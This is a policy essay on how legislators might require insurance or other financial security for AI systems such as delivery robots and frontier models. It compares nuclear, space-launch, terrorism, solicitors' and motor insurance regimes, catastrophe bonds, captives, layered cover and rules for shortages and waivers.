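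Medical groups rejected that conclusion, arguing that lawsuits and premiums had fallen since Texas reformed medical liability in 2003 (Claims Journal, 2005). A recovering insurance market could also have brought premiums down, so their argument does not refute the study. But insurers set prices for future claims, so they may have had reason to worry even though past payouts were flat.

Regulators can also ask insurers what cover they would sell. If insurers will cover a developer for $300 million but not for $2 billion, they probably lack capital for the larger sum, since they have not rejected the developer. If they would cover a robot operator once it installed a remote stop button, they are refusing because of safety, and the operator has a reason to install one. It would have no such reason if nothing it did could change their decision.

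These checks work much less well for frontier developers, because the developers use similar methods and insurers have no unrelated risk, like Californian earthquakes, to compare them with. If an insurer had raised Anthropic's premium after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems, it might have learned about a danger common to both companies or it might have been short of capital, and a regulator could not tell which from the price alone. A developer's own risk also changes with each new model, so a regulator can rarely be sure that the risk has stayed the same.

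Claims records don't help assess the risk of catastrophes that have not happened, because a safe developer and a dangerous one can both have no claims. Even with 15 years of records, the Texas researchers did not publish until 2005, long after premiums began to climb. A regulator might have only a few weeks to respond after a leading developer loses its insurance.

Insurers that refuse to cover a model may not know whether it is dangerous or whether they just do not understand it. Their caution about nuclear reactors was justified, because their estimate of the accident rate proved more accurate than the government's. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price risks well when they know about the danger but cannot measure it, and badly when nobody has thought of it. A frontier model could pose both kinds of risk.

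When it is unclear why an insurer refused cover, the regulator has to consider the harm a wrong decision could do. Wrongly stopping a robot company deprives its owners, workers and customers of a useful business, while wrongly letting it continue uninsured may leave an injured pedestrian without up to €2 million in compensation. If a model could cause a catastrophe, wrongly letting its training continue could do far more harm than wrongly stopping it. Weil's position is therefore easier to defend for the most dangerous training runs than for an ordinary robot operator. Even for those runs, the case for stopping should rest on tests of the model, because an insurer can refuse to cover a model it has never examined.

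## Choosing who must hold security, in what form and how much

Regulators will face fewer of these decisions if the law doesn't depend on every firm finding a willing insurer. The rules on who must hold security, what counts as security and how much is required affect how easily one reluctant insurer can stop an activity.

### One party or all of them

Under the Parliament's 2020 text, both operators of a delivery robot must insure against the same accident. Suppose a city has 1,000 robots, and each robot's two operators buy separate €2 million policies. The policies add up to €4 billion, although one accident per robot could cost at most €2 billion under the cap. If insurers will risk only €2 billion, 500 robots have to stop because half of that capacity goes to duplicate policies.

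Channelling avoids this by placing either the liability or the duty to insure on one party. Trout would channel the liability itself to the model's developer, and he expects this to reduce litigation as well.

American law on commercial space launches requires the launch company to insure the other parties involved, without making it liable in their place. Under the U.S. Code, the launch company's policy must also protect the federal government, the company's contractors and customers, and the customers' contractors. If a rocket falls on a warehouse and the owner sues the launch company, the satellite's owner and the engine supplier, one policy covers all three. These businesses must also waive claims against each other for damage to their own property and injuries to their own employees.

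Motor insurance is a better model for street robots. After paying the victim, a motor insurer can recover from anyone else at fault, so a garage that repairs brakes still has a reason to be careful. A robot law could require whoever registers the robot to buy the policy, and give the insurer a right to recover from the software supplier. That right would be worth little if a contract could cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees, as OpenAI's standard terms do, so the law would have to override such caps for injuries to bystanders.

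This arrangement suits ordinary accidents, but not the 5,000 caused by the faulty update. Each operator's insurer would see one €2 million policy and might not know that thousands of other policies depended on the same software. The law could therefore make the software company hold separate security for faults that affect many customers at once. A victim would still claim from the robot's insurer, which would then claim the money back from the software company.

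For frontier models, the developer is the natural party to hold security. There are only a few developers, a regulator can identify them, and they control the training and testing. Requiring every business that uses their models to hold security would take thousands of policies against the same catastrophe.

### What each form of security depends on

Faure and Li want legislators to accept forms of security other than insurance. The alternatives draw on different parties' money, so some would remain available if insurers withdrew and others would not.

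| Form | Who pays the victim | If insurers leave | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | An insurer | Cover ends at renewal or after notice | Depends on insurers' willingness to sell |
| Surety bond | A surety, which then reclaims the money from the firm | May disappear too, because many sureties are insurers | Hard to get for a firm that could not repay |
| Bank guarantee | A bank, which then reclaims the money from the firm | Still available to firms with good credit | Uses up credit that the firm needs for its business |
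| Captive | An insurance company that the firm owns | Continues, but may lose its reinsurance | The parent company may take the money back |
| Mutual | An insurer that its members own | Continues if it can manage without reinsurance | One disaster may exhaust a small membership |
| Tested self-insurance | The firm itself | Continues | The disaster may also ruin the firm |

A surety bond looks like insurance to the victim but works more like a loan to the firm. If the surety pays a $5 million judgment, the firm owes it $5 million. The firm therefore keeps its full incentive to take care, as long as it can repay. But a sensible surety will turn away a firm that could not repay, and these judgment-proof firms are the ones for which legislators wanted a mandate. A bank has the same reason to refuse such a firm a guarantee, or to demand cash as collateral.

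A captive's ability to pay victims depends on the assets it holds. A captive with $1 billion in government bonds can pay even after its parent collapses, but one that has lent the $1 billion back to its parent has only a claim on a bankrupt company. A law that allows captives should therefore require them to keep their assets outside the group. This would not answer Trout's objection that captives are too close to their owners to restrain them, so the law would also need an outside body to check the developer's safety work.

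Mutuals can keep a duty to insure workable when few other insurers will sell the cover. American nuclear plants must carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance per site to stabilise and clean up the reactor after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) names only one company that provides it, the plants' own mutual. Its members have a strong reason to keep it open because they need the cover to operate, but they would have no other insurer to turn to if it failed.

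Developers can self-insure even when insurance is scarce, but they may be unable to pay when victims need the money. Suppose a developer has $8 billion in cash, $12 billion of chips and data centres, and models and customer contracts worth $20 billion. It owes lenders $10 billion, so its net worth is $30 billion. It would easily pass a test requiring a net worth of $10 billion, and would still just pass if the test excluded the models and contracts.

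Then one of its models causes a disaster with $10 billion of claims. The government orders the model offline, customers leave, and the models and contracts become worthless. The chips and data centres sell for half their former value. The company now has $14 billion. If its loans are secured on its assets, the lenders take $10 billion first, and victims share the remaining $4 billion and recover 40% of their losses. A separate trust holding $10 billion in government bonds would have paid them in full.

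BP paid for Deepwater Horizon from its own resources because its other oil fields kept producing. A developer whose products all rely on one family of models might have no comparable source of income.

### California's rule for driverless cars

California shows how a law can accept several forms of security. In early 2025, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.04* required a manufacturer to show that it could pay $5 million in judgments for injury, death or property damage before it tested autonomous vehicles on public roads. The manufacturer could use insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. The state rewrote its rules in April 2026 and kept all three forms, according to Inside Global Tech.

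The manufacturer must hold the security, and the state can check that it does when issuing the permit. This is a simple form of channelling, although it does not stop a victim from suing someone else.

A company that loses its insurer could still test its cars under these rules, but its options are limited. The bond must come from a surety insurer licensed in California or an approved out-of-state one, so the insurers that stop selling liability cover may also stop selling bonds. The rule also excludes "a deposit in lieu of bond", so a start-up could not meet the duty by depositing $5 million with the state.

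The California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance* requires audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years. A two-year-old company that had just raised $50 million would presumably fail, while an older one that was rapidly losing money might pass. If insurers and sureties both withdrew, the younger company would have to stop operating even though it had ten times the required sum in the bank. Accepting deposits as security would fix this at little cost.

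For a small test fleet, $5 million is manageable, and a large carmaker's net worth is adequate proof that it can pay. But the certificate does not reserve any money for victims. Applying the same test to frontier developers at $5 billion would therefore leave victims without secured funds if a developer failed along with its model.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors outside the insurance industry could also supply some of the money. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to such investors, and Reti and Weil propose doing the same with AI risk in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

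A developer would set up a separate company to sell a catastrophe bond. Investors, mainly hedge funds and specialist insurance funds, would buy the bond, and the company would hold their money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, much like a premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the losses. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended.

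Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top, because the risk is new and hard to measure. The coupon would be 10–14%, so $500 million of protection would cost a developer $50–70 million a year. They also propose an independent index of each developer's safety, with higher coupons for those that scored badly. The index would need reliable tests of frontier models, which insurers do not have either.

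The trigger determines when investors lose their money, and each version they consider has a cost:

- If the bond pays when a court awards damages, the payment matches the liability, but victims may wait years.
- If it pays when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, the money arrives sooner but may miss the actual disaster.
- If it pays when AI losses across the industry pass a set total, nobody has to argue about which developer was responsible, but each developer has less reason to be careful.

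A developer's bond that pays only if a model seizes computing resources would give victims nothing if the model instead helped someone make a biological weapon. A mandate should therefore count a bond only if it pays whenever the developer owes damages. Reti and Weil's compromise would set the money aside when a technical failure occurred and release it once a court confirmed liability. This would also work if the first trigger were broad enough. The law would also have to give victims a direct claim on the money, so that the developer's other creditors could not take it.

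Investors in a bond pay at the start, so they cannot withdraw their money after bad news the way the airlines' insurers withdrew cover in 2001. This protects victims against a mid-term cancellation, but the developer is still exposed if investors refuse to buy another bond when the first one ends.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI disaster would probably bring down AI share prices on the same day, so a fund that held AI disaster bonds and AI shares would lose on both. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but the cost would raise the bond's coupon.

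The market for these bonds would probably also be small. If five developers each paid $10 million a year in coupons, that would support $350–500 million of bonds in total. Reti and Weil think regulation and growing confidence could raise this to $3–5 billion within years, but they have no sales to base that on. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be greater than developers and regulators had assumed. A lack of buyers might also mean that investors could not judge the risk, and the same difficulty arises when an insurer refuses cover.

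### The required sum and the cap on liability

Drafters often use the same figure for the amount a firm must insure and the most it can owe. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion holds the required $2 billion of security and causes $10 billion of harm.

| Liability rule | What the security pays | What victims can still claim from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Cap of $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
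| Cap of $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |

The insurer's risk is the same in each row because the policy limit sets the most it can pay. A low liability cap mainly protects the developer, which supports Faure and Li's view that an insurance mandate can work without one.

The Price-Anderson Act caps liability for American nuclear accidents. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the cap for a large reactor equals the financial protection that the government requires, plus a possible surcharge. If private insurance shrank, the required protection and the cap would both fall, so victims would be entitled to less compensation and have less security for it. Congress promises to consider further compensation above the cap, but victims would have to wait for it to act.

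Insurance is a small part of the nuclear total, so halving it would lower the cap by less than 2%. If an AI scheme relied mainly on insurance and tied its cap to insurance in the same way, halving the insurance could remove almost half of what victims could claim.

### Limits that follow the market

The nuclear and space-launch laws both lower the required insurance when insurers will not sell enough. The operator of a large reactor must carry "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources". A launch company does not have to hold more than "the maximum liability insurance available on the world market at reasonable cost", if that is less than the statute's fixed ceilings.

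Neither passage defines "reasonable cost", so a drafter who borrows the wording should name the official who decides and require that official to compare premiums with expected claims. An advantage of the space-launch wording is that the regulator must look for cover worldwide before lowering the required sum.

The security a launch company must hold also depends on how dangerous the launch is. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss, which the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) defines as the largest loss "reasonably expected to result" from the launch. The company must be able to pay that amount, up to $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property. If the FAA puts the probable loss to the public at $300 million but insurers will sell only $200 million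 of cover at a reasonable price, the company can launch after buying the $200 million.

Officials could make a similar estimate for a street robot from its weight, its speed and the number of people nearby. Nobody can yet make a convincing one for a frontier model, so legislators would have to choose the fixed sum by judgment and rely on the availability limit to correct it.

A flexible limit protects victims only if someone else pays for what the insurance no longer covers. In the launch example, the government's layer starts where the required insurance ends, so it would start at $200 million instead of $300 million. The U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* sets that layer at up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, now roughly $3 billion or more. The layer excludes losses from the licensee's wilful misconduct, and the government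 can pay only if Congress provides the money. The launch company is again responsible for claims above the layer.

Under the same section, the government may pay a claim that a policy does not cover because of an exclusion that is usual for that type of insurance. An equivalent clause for AI would protect a pedestrian whose claim fell under a new standard exclusion, but it would also let insurers pass a risk to taxpayers by all adopting the same exclusion. The launch programme is temporary, and Congress has extended it to September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

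### Charging the whole industry afterwards

Price-Anderson supplements ordinary insurance with retrospective premiums, which every member of the industry pays after one member causes a large loss. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. A court can trigger a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. With the surcharge and the site's private cover, the total comes to just over $16 billion.

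Reactor owners keep their money until an accident happens, so the scheme is cheap to run. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the first $500 million of cover costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of the amount covered. Frontier AI developers could expect to pay far more. At the 6–10% that insurers suggested to Trout, the same cover would cost $30–50 million a year.

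Money collected only after harm has occurred may come late or not at all. The law limits how much owners pay for each reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. To pay victims sooner, the government can borrow or ask Congress for the money, and the owners repay it with interest. If an owner cannot pay, the government can guarantee its share and take a claim over the plant and its revenues. An AI scheme without such powers might not be able to collect the money promised.

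The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 tested only the first layer. Insurers had $140 million available and within days were advancing living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The accident showed that a dedicated pool can pay quickly, but not how well the retrospective premiums would work.

Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but this does little harm because a special scheme covers them. AI exclusions would also matter less if a mandate had already put specialist cover in place.

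### Sharing losses with the state

The American terrorism-insurance programme starts sharing losses between insurers and the government at a much lower level. Congress created it after the September 2001 attacks, when terrorism cover almost disappeared. It applies to attacks that the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism, once insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, and neither pays more once total losses reach $100 billion. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives these figures for 2025.

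Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in eligible premiums last year and has $700 million of losses from a certified attack. It pays the first $200 million. The government pays $400 million of the remaining $500 million, and the insurer pays the other $100 million. Because the insurer bears $300 million in total, it still has a reason to choose its customers and set their premiums carefully. But the programme helps insurers that have already sold policies, so by itself it would not provide cover for a developer that every insurer had refused.

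Another weak point is that the programme has an expiry date. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically and removed cover from businesses across the country, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. If those businesses had been legally required to hold AI cover and had lost it in the same way, they would all have been in breach immediately.

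The US federal terrorism insurance law expires at the end of 2027. By September 2026, the House and Senate had passed different seven-year extensions (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). On 8 December, the House passed the Senate's version, which would extend the programme to 2034, and sent it to the President (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). Insurers had pressed for an early vote because they were already negotiating policies that would run past 2027.

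| | Nuclear plants | Space launches | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payer | Insurance of $500 million per site | Insurance or other security, up to $500 million for claims by the public | The insurer, up to 20% of its eligible premiums |
| Next payer | All reactor owners, about $15 billion plus the surcharge | The government, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars | The government 80%, the insurer 20% |
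| Losses above that | Congress decides | The launch company | Outside the programme above $100 billion |
| Expiry | End of 2065, for new reactors | September 2028 | End of 2027, or 2034 if the President signs |

### A $10 billion example

A legislator could combine these methods into a tower of layers. As an illustration, suppose six frontier developers must each be able to cover a $10 billion disaster. Insurance pays the first $500 million, the amount the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and its co-authors suggested. The developer's captive insurer and catastrophe bonds provide the next $1.5 billion. The six developers then contribute up to $500 million each, and the state pays the last $5 billion.

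If a disaster costs $4 billion, the insurer pays $500 million, the captive and bonds pay $1.5 billion, and the six developers split the remaining $2 billion at about $333 million each, so the state pays nothing.

If insurers halve the cover they will sell, they leave a $250 million gap. Where the gap appears depends on whether the higher layers start at fixed amounts or move down.

| Payer | Before the shortage | After it, with fixed layers | After it, with layers that move down |
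|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0–0.5 billion | $0–0.25 billion | $0–0.25 billion |
| Captive and bonds | $0.5–2 billion | $0.5–2 billion | $0.25–1.75 billion |
| Six developers | $2–5 billion | $2–5 billion | $1.75–4.75 billion |
| State | $5–10 billion | $5–10 billion | $4.75–9.75 billion |
| No secured payer | None | $0.25–0.5 billion | $9.75–10 billion |

With fixed layers, a $400 million accident would leave $150 million of claims without security. If the layers moved down, the captive and bonds would pay that $150 million, and some claims would lack security only if the loss exceeded $9.75 billion. Smaller disasters are probably more common than the largest ones, so moving the unsecured gap to the top protects more victims. The contracts for each layer would have to allow for this from the start, because bond investors will not agree to pay at lower losses after they have set their price.

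The state could also fill the $250 million gap, or each of the six developers could promise about $42 million more. If the developer itself has the money, the best solution is for it to put another $250 million into its captive, because this restores the full $10 billion without making rivals or taxpayers pay for its risk. Covering the gap with catastrophe bonds would cost $25–35 million a year at Reti and Weil's prices, if investors were still buying them.

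The example may be optimistic even before the shortage, because OpenAI's reported cover would not fill the first layer and captive insurers would have to supply most of the second.

### Subsidy, weaker care and a small pool

Critics call Price-Anderson an unjustified subsidy because its liability limits protect nuclear companies from the full cost of a major accident, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, replies in its *Position Statement #54* that the law has benefited the public "at minimal cost to the taxpayer". This reply is weak because a promise to pay for a disaster is valuable even in years without one, just as house insurance is valuable even if the house doesn't burn down.

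If the disaster in the example had a 1% chance each year and would cost the full $10 billion, the state's layer would have an expected cost of $50 million a year. Investors using Reti and Weil's pricing would want $250–350 million for the same cover. A government can reasonably charge less than investors because it can borrow the money after a disaster instead of holding it beforehand. Charging nothing would subsidize AI developers, and legislators who want to do that should say so openly.

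The fee also affects how careful a developer is. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster, reducing expected harm by $50 million a year. If a captive provides the whole second layer, the saving is divided as follows.

| Who bears the loss | Share of the $10 billion | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through its captive and its own share of the pool | $2 billion | $10 million |
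| Its insurer | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million |
| The other five developers | $2.5 billion | $12.5 million |
| The state | $5 billion | $25 million |

If the insurer passes on its saving, the developer gains $12.5 million from the precaution, so it does not spend the $30 million. A developer with $50 billion and no tower would have taken the precaution because it faced the whole loss, so a free state layer would have made it less careful. If the state charged a fee that fell by $25 million when the developer became safer, the gain would rise to $37.5 million, more than the precaution costs. The fee for government cover under Price-Anderson depends mainly on the size of the reactor, so it does not work this way.

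If a state could not measure safety well enough to set such a fee, it could pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer. The law would have to leave liability uncapped, or at least set the cap well above the required security. This would preserve a rich developer's incentive to take care, but would do little to motivate a developer that a disaster would bankrupt. The other developers' $12.5 million also helps, because it gives them the same reason to be strict with a careless rival that members of Trout's mutual would have.

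The small number of developers is harder to overcome. The nuclear pool would lose about 1% of its money if one of the 95 reactor owners' shares went unpaid, but a pool of six developers would lose a sixth, or $500 million of its $3 billion, if the one that caused the disaster went bankrupt. The other five might also be in trouble, because customers and investors could abandon the whole industry at once. To match the nuclear pool's $15 billion, each of the six would have to promise $2.5 billion.

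The space-launch law has no such pool. SpaceX makes five of every six American launches, so a pool of launch companies would largely be SpaceX insuring itself. Frontier AI is less concentrated, but the comparison suggests relying more on each developer's own money, with the state covering losses beyond that instead of an industry pool.

If a legislator still wants a pool, the developers could pay into it in advance. At $100 million each per year, six developers would raise the full $3 billion in five years, and a member that later went bankrupt would already have paid its share. A flat contribution would be much harder for a new company to afford than for Anthropic, so the law could base contributions on the computing power each developer uses for training. Until the fund was full, the state would have to guarantee the rest.

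## Writing the rules for when cover cannot be bought

When insurers leave, a regulator can use only the powers the law already gives it. Legislators therefore have to decide beforehand how the duty to insure starts, what counts as a shortage of cover, what departing insurers still owe, and which activities may continue without full cover.

### Starting the duty

American law requires owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set later deadlines for smaller firms. According to GAO's *Ability of Underground Petroleum Storage Tank Owners to Comply*, more insurers offered tank cover and more states created clean-up funds after the agency set its deadlines. The deadlines may have prompted this growth, although American liability insurance was also recovering from the crisis of the mid-1980s. EPA (1991) proposed postponing the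 October deadline for owners of twelve or fewer tanks, because many still could not get insurance.

The EU's Environmental Liability Directive called for a study of the insurance market before any duty to insure. Article 14(2), which LawPlayer reproduces, required the Commission to report by April 2010 on whether insurance was available at reasonable cost. The report also had to consider phasing in a duty, capping it and exempting low-risk activities. The Commission then decided not to propose an EU-wide duty, and Koller's *Insurers welcome EC decision on environmental damage liability* reports that the insurers' federation was pleased.

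A legislator can combine the two approaches. The statute would set out the duty to insure for each class of AI system, but the duty would begin only twelve months after the regulator published a finding that the insurance market for that class could support it. The regulator would have to publish a finding every year, with reasons, so that officials could not postpone the duty by staying silent. A month before the start date, it would check that the same insurers were still selling cover.

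Requiring large firms to insure first makes the early market easier to supply, but it leaves the firms least able to pay damages uninsured the longest. The EPA addressed this by keeping its technical rules for preventing leaks in force. EPA (1994) gave Native American tribes until the end of 1998 to show that they could pay, but only for tanks that met those rules. An AI law could likewise give a small robot company more time to get insurance if its robots had a speed limit and a remote stop button.

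Operators should have to report from the first day, before anyone has to insure. Every operator would report its accidents, claims and settlements, including confidential ones. Any operator that looked for insurance would also report the quotes, refusals and exclusions it received, which the EU's planned reviews left out. If the regulator published the figures without names, insurers could use them to set prices.

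### Deciding that cover is unavailable

A statute could define a shortage like this:

*Cover is unavailable to a class of operators when insurers will not sell the required amount, on the required terms, to a typical firm in that class that meets the safety rules, at a premium below three times that firm's expected claims.*

The words "on the required terms" prevent insurers from meeting the definition with a policy that excludes AI injuries, and "typical firm" prevents a dangerous company from claiming a shortage because insurers have refused to cover it. The multiple of three might suit delivery robots, but it would be too low for frontier developers. The ordinary cost of capital can raise the premium for a rare $1 billion disaster to four times the expected claims, so the regulator would always find a shortage.

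The law must also specify what triggers the decision. Counting refusals is the fastest method. Until July 2025, insurance agents in Florida needed three written refusals before they could place a property with a surplus lines insurer, meaning one outside the state's ordinary licensing system. According to McDermott's *Florida Set to Repeal Diligent Search for Surplus Lines Policies*, the refusals had to come from insurers that sold that type of cover. Wording published by the Florida House of Representatives also required separate documents for each risk and reasonable checks of what the agent reported. The state agents' association still called the rule a waste of time, according to Insurance Journal's *End to Florida Agents’ ‘Diligent Effort’ Rule on Surplus Lines Takes Effect* (2025). Four other states had already repealed theirs.

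The Florida rule determined only which insurers could sell a policy. If three refusals excused a firm from insuring at all, the firm would have far more reason to cheat. It could send three insurers an incomplete safety file and collect its refusals within a week. An honest frontier developer might fail to qualify because it could not find three insurers to ask.

A price threshold extends the rule to firms that are offered cover they cannot afford, but whether a quote is too expensive is partly a matter of opinion. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which supervises law firms in England and Wales, describes an example in *Professional indemnity insurance extended policy cessation period* (2016). A firm thought its insurer's quote was too high and kept looking until it entered the period in which it had to prepare to close, although it could have bought cover all along.

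A threshold in euros would also excuse the wrong firms. Suppose a robot operator has a 1% chance each year of a €2 million claim, so its expected claims are €20,000 a year, and the law excuses anyone quoted more than €60,000. A careless operator with a 3% chance of the same claim has expected claims of €60,000. Once the insurer adds its costs, even a fair premium exceeds the threshold, and the more dangerous firm is excused from insuring. The threshold therefore has to be a multiple of a typical firm's expected claims, although insurers could still charge just under it.

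The EU assesses availability across the whole market for export credit insurance, which pays an exporter when a foreign buyer does not. State insurers may cover short-term sales to most rich countries only if the Commission finds that private insurers lack capacity. Under the European Commission (2021) rules, officials first check whether a major insurer has withdrawn, or whether the amounts insured or the share of applications accepted has fallen significantly within six months. They then consult, usually for no more than 20 working days.

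A finding of this kind is harder for one firm to manipulate, but it can come too late if insurers leave within days, as the airlines' insurers did. The Commission can act quickly when the cause is obvious. It opened a consultation about Covid-19 on 23 March 2020 and made its finding on 27 March (European Commission, 2020). A slow retreat, in which insurers add exclusions at each renewal, might never appear in the totals.

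German insurers wanted a numerical test, such as a fall of 20–30% in insured amounts and acceptance ratios within twelve months, according to their association, GDV. That would make the decision more predictable. But if six frontier developers each had the same amount of cover and one lost all of it, the total would fall by only 17%, which is below that range.

Insurers can also exaggerate their willingness to sell in order to keep the state out of their market. For certain export risks, the European Commission puts the burden of proof on insurers. A government asks the main insurers and brokers, who should together represent about half the market, for their terms and the amounts they insure. If they do not show within 30 days that cover exists, the Commission treats it as unavailable.

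Under the best trigger for AI, refusals of cover would start an inquiry and a supervisor would make the decision. Two documented refusals, or one cancellation, would oblige the supervisor to ask insurers for firm terms within 30 days. The supervisor would then apply the statutory definition, including the price test. Existing cover would have to last at least as long as the inquiry, so the rules on cancellation matter as much as the trigger.

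### What departing insurers still owe

The SRA sets unusually strict terms for solicitors' insurance. An insurer can cancel only in narrow circumstances, such as when a replacement policy begins. If a firm has no new policy when its old one expires, the old insurer must cover it for another 30 days while it looks for one. If the firm still has none, the insurer must cover it for a further 60 days, during which the firm may finish existing work but not take on new work. The firm must tell the SRA within five business days of entering either period and must plan for an orderly closure while it is still looking, according to the SRA's *Professional indemnity insurance*.

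An AI law could require insurers to give both the regulator and the firm 90 days' notice before cancelling a policy. German motor insurance offers a way to enforce this. An insurer that ends a policy without telling the vehicle registration office stays liable for claims indefinitely, as the financial supervisor BaFin explains.

Victims also need a right to claim from the insurer. According to Fenchurch Law's *Comparing English and German Insurance Law*, both countries give this right to people injured by vehicles but differ fundamentally on other liability insurance, so an AI statute should create the right expressly. The American tank law, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, weakens the right in two ways. A victim can claim from the insurer only if the tank's owner is bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts, and the insurer can use any defence it would have had against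 the owner, so the victim may receive nothing if the owner lied on its insurance application.

Faure and Li would stop an insurer from using defences based on its contract with the policyholder. The SRA has such a rule for solicitors, whose insurers must pay even if the firm obtained the policy by fraud. A fair compromise for AI would make the insurer pay the victim and then let it recover the money from the firm that lied.

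Exclusions need similar control. The SRA publishes a list of permitted exclusions, and insurers may not add to it. It also requires at least £2 million or £3 million of cover for each claim, depending on the type of firm, with no yearly maximum. But insurers may treat claims from "similar acts or omissions" in related matters as one claim. An AI statute should itself define when insurers may combine claims, because the definition would determine whether 5,000 accidents caused by a faulty update counted as one claim or 5,000.

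Solicitors' insurers must provide six years of run-off cover, which pays claims that arrive after a firm has closed. The Parliament's 2020 text would have given injured people 30 years to claim, and few insurers would sell a policy that stayed open that long. A legislator could require insurers to cover claims for six or ten years and leave later claims to a public fund.

Each of these protections makes insurers more reluctant to sell. Suppose a robot operator's premium is €20,000, run-off cover would cost €40,000, and 5% of such operators close each year without paying for it. The insurer would then have to add €2,000 to every premium, a rise of 10%. A ban on cancellation is harder to price, because the insurer must keep covering a developer even after learning that its new model is dangerous. Insurance Europe warns that limits on insurers' freedom of contract could also stifle new kinds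 of policy.

Solicitors can still buy insurance on strict terms, but insurers understand solicitors' mistakes far better than those of AI systems. If insurers will not accept every protection for AI, legislators should give up the fraud rule and the longest run-off periods first. They should keep the rules on notice, direct action and exclusions, because without them a valid certificate might be worth nothing to an injured pedestrian.

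### A response in four steps

Once the supervisor has found a shortage, the regulator should use the mildest measure that works.

| Step | What changes | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other security | Bonds, guarantees, trusts and sound captives count, alone or combined | Nobody, because the law always allows it | Permanently |
| Lower limit | The required sum falls to what firms can obtain | Insurance supervisor | Until the next yearly finding |
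| Waiver | Firms may operate with a shortfall, under extra safety conditions | Insurance supervisor and AI regulator together | 180 days |
| Partial suspension | The riskiest activity stops and the rest continues | AI regulator | Until the firm has the required security |

The two authorities need to work together on the waiver because only the insurance supervisor can see whether insurers are short of capital, and only the AI regulator can judge a developer's safety tests.

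The American tank law has a waiver clause that an AI law could use as a model. The environmental regulator may suspend the duty for a class of tanks if acceptable security is "not generally available" and either the owners are forming a mutual or the state is setting up a fund. The suspension lasts at most 180 days. The regulator may renew it only if there has been substantial progress on the mutual, or if it finds that neither a mutual nor a state fund is possible. The second ground could allow a waiver to be renewed indefinitely, so an AI law should send such cases back to the legislature.

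A waiver can be limited to one activity, as it was in Australia. Health practitioners there must have insurance, but midwives in private practice could not get cover for home births, so the law exempted them for the birth itself. They still had to insure their care before and after it. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Safety and quality guidelines for privately practising midwives* made the exemption conditional on a second qualified practitioner at the birth, documented procedures for risks and incidents, and the woman's written consent after the midwife had told her in writing that there was no insurance.

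A pedestrian cannot give that kind of consent to a delivery robot, so the conditions for an AI waiver have to reduce the harm itself, for example by keeping robots off crowded pavements. Conditions for a frontier developer could include outside tests before each release and a ban on publishing model weights.

A waiver should end automatically unless both authorities publish a new finding. If cover returns earlier, firms need time to buy it. Australian midwives got 18 months after a suitable policy went on sale in July 2025. For a few AI companies whose brokers are already looking for cover, 60 days would be enough.

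A legislator could also create an insurer of last resort or a guarantee fund. According to the Legal Services Board, English solicitors once had a pool for firms that no insurer would take, but the SRA closed it in 2013 and replaced it with the 90-day timetable. A guarantee fund protects victims without keeping the firm in business. Verkehrsopferhilfe, the German motor fund, pays people hurt in road accidents when the driver's insurer becomes insolvent. An AI fund could do the same and also pay when a firm's cover has lapsed. A fund is the safer choice for a legislator who doubts that a pool could turn away dangerous firms.

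### A cancellation in May

Suppose a developer must hold $500 million of security for injuries and property damage. It has $300 million in cash and a claims-made policy for the full $500 million, running from January to December. In March, its model gives a hospital the wrong drug doses and injures several patients. On 1 May, the insurer announces that it is leaving the AI market because of losses on other business.

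| Date | Under the rules above | Under a mandate that accepts only insurance and has no rules for a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | The insurer gives the developer and the regulator 90 days' notice | The insurer gives the developer the 30 days' notice in its contract |
| 31 May | Other insurers have told the supervisor that they will sell at most $200 million to any frontier developer, so it finds a shortage | Cover ends, and the developer must shut down or break the law |
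| 30 July | The old cover ends. The developer has a new $200 million policy and $150 million in a trust. The regulator lowers the requirement to $400 million and waives the missing $50 million for 180 days | The developer is still closed or operating illegally, because a $200 million policy is too small and a trust does not count |
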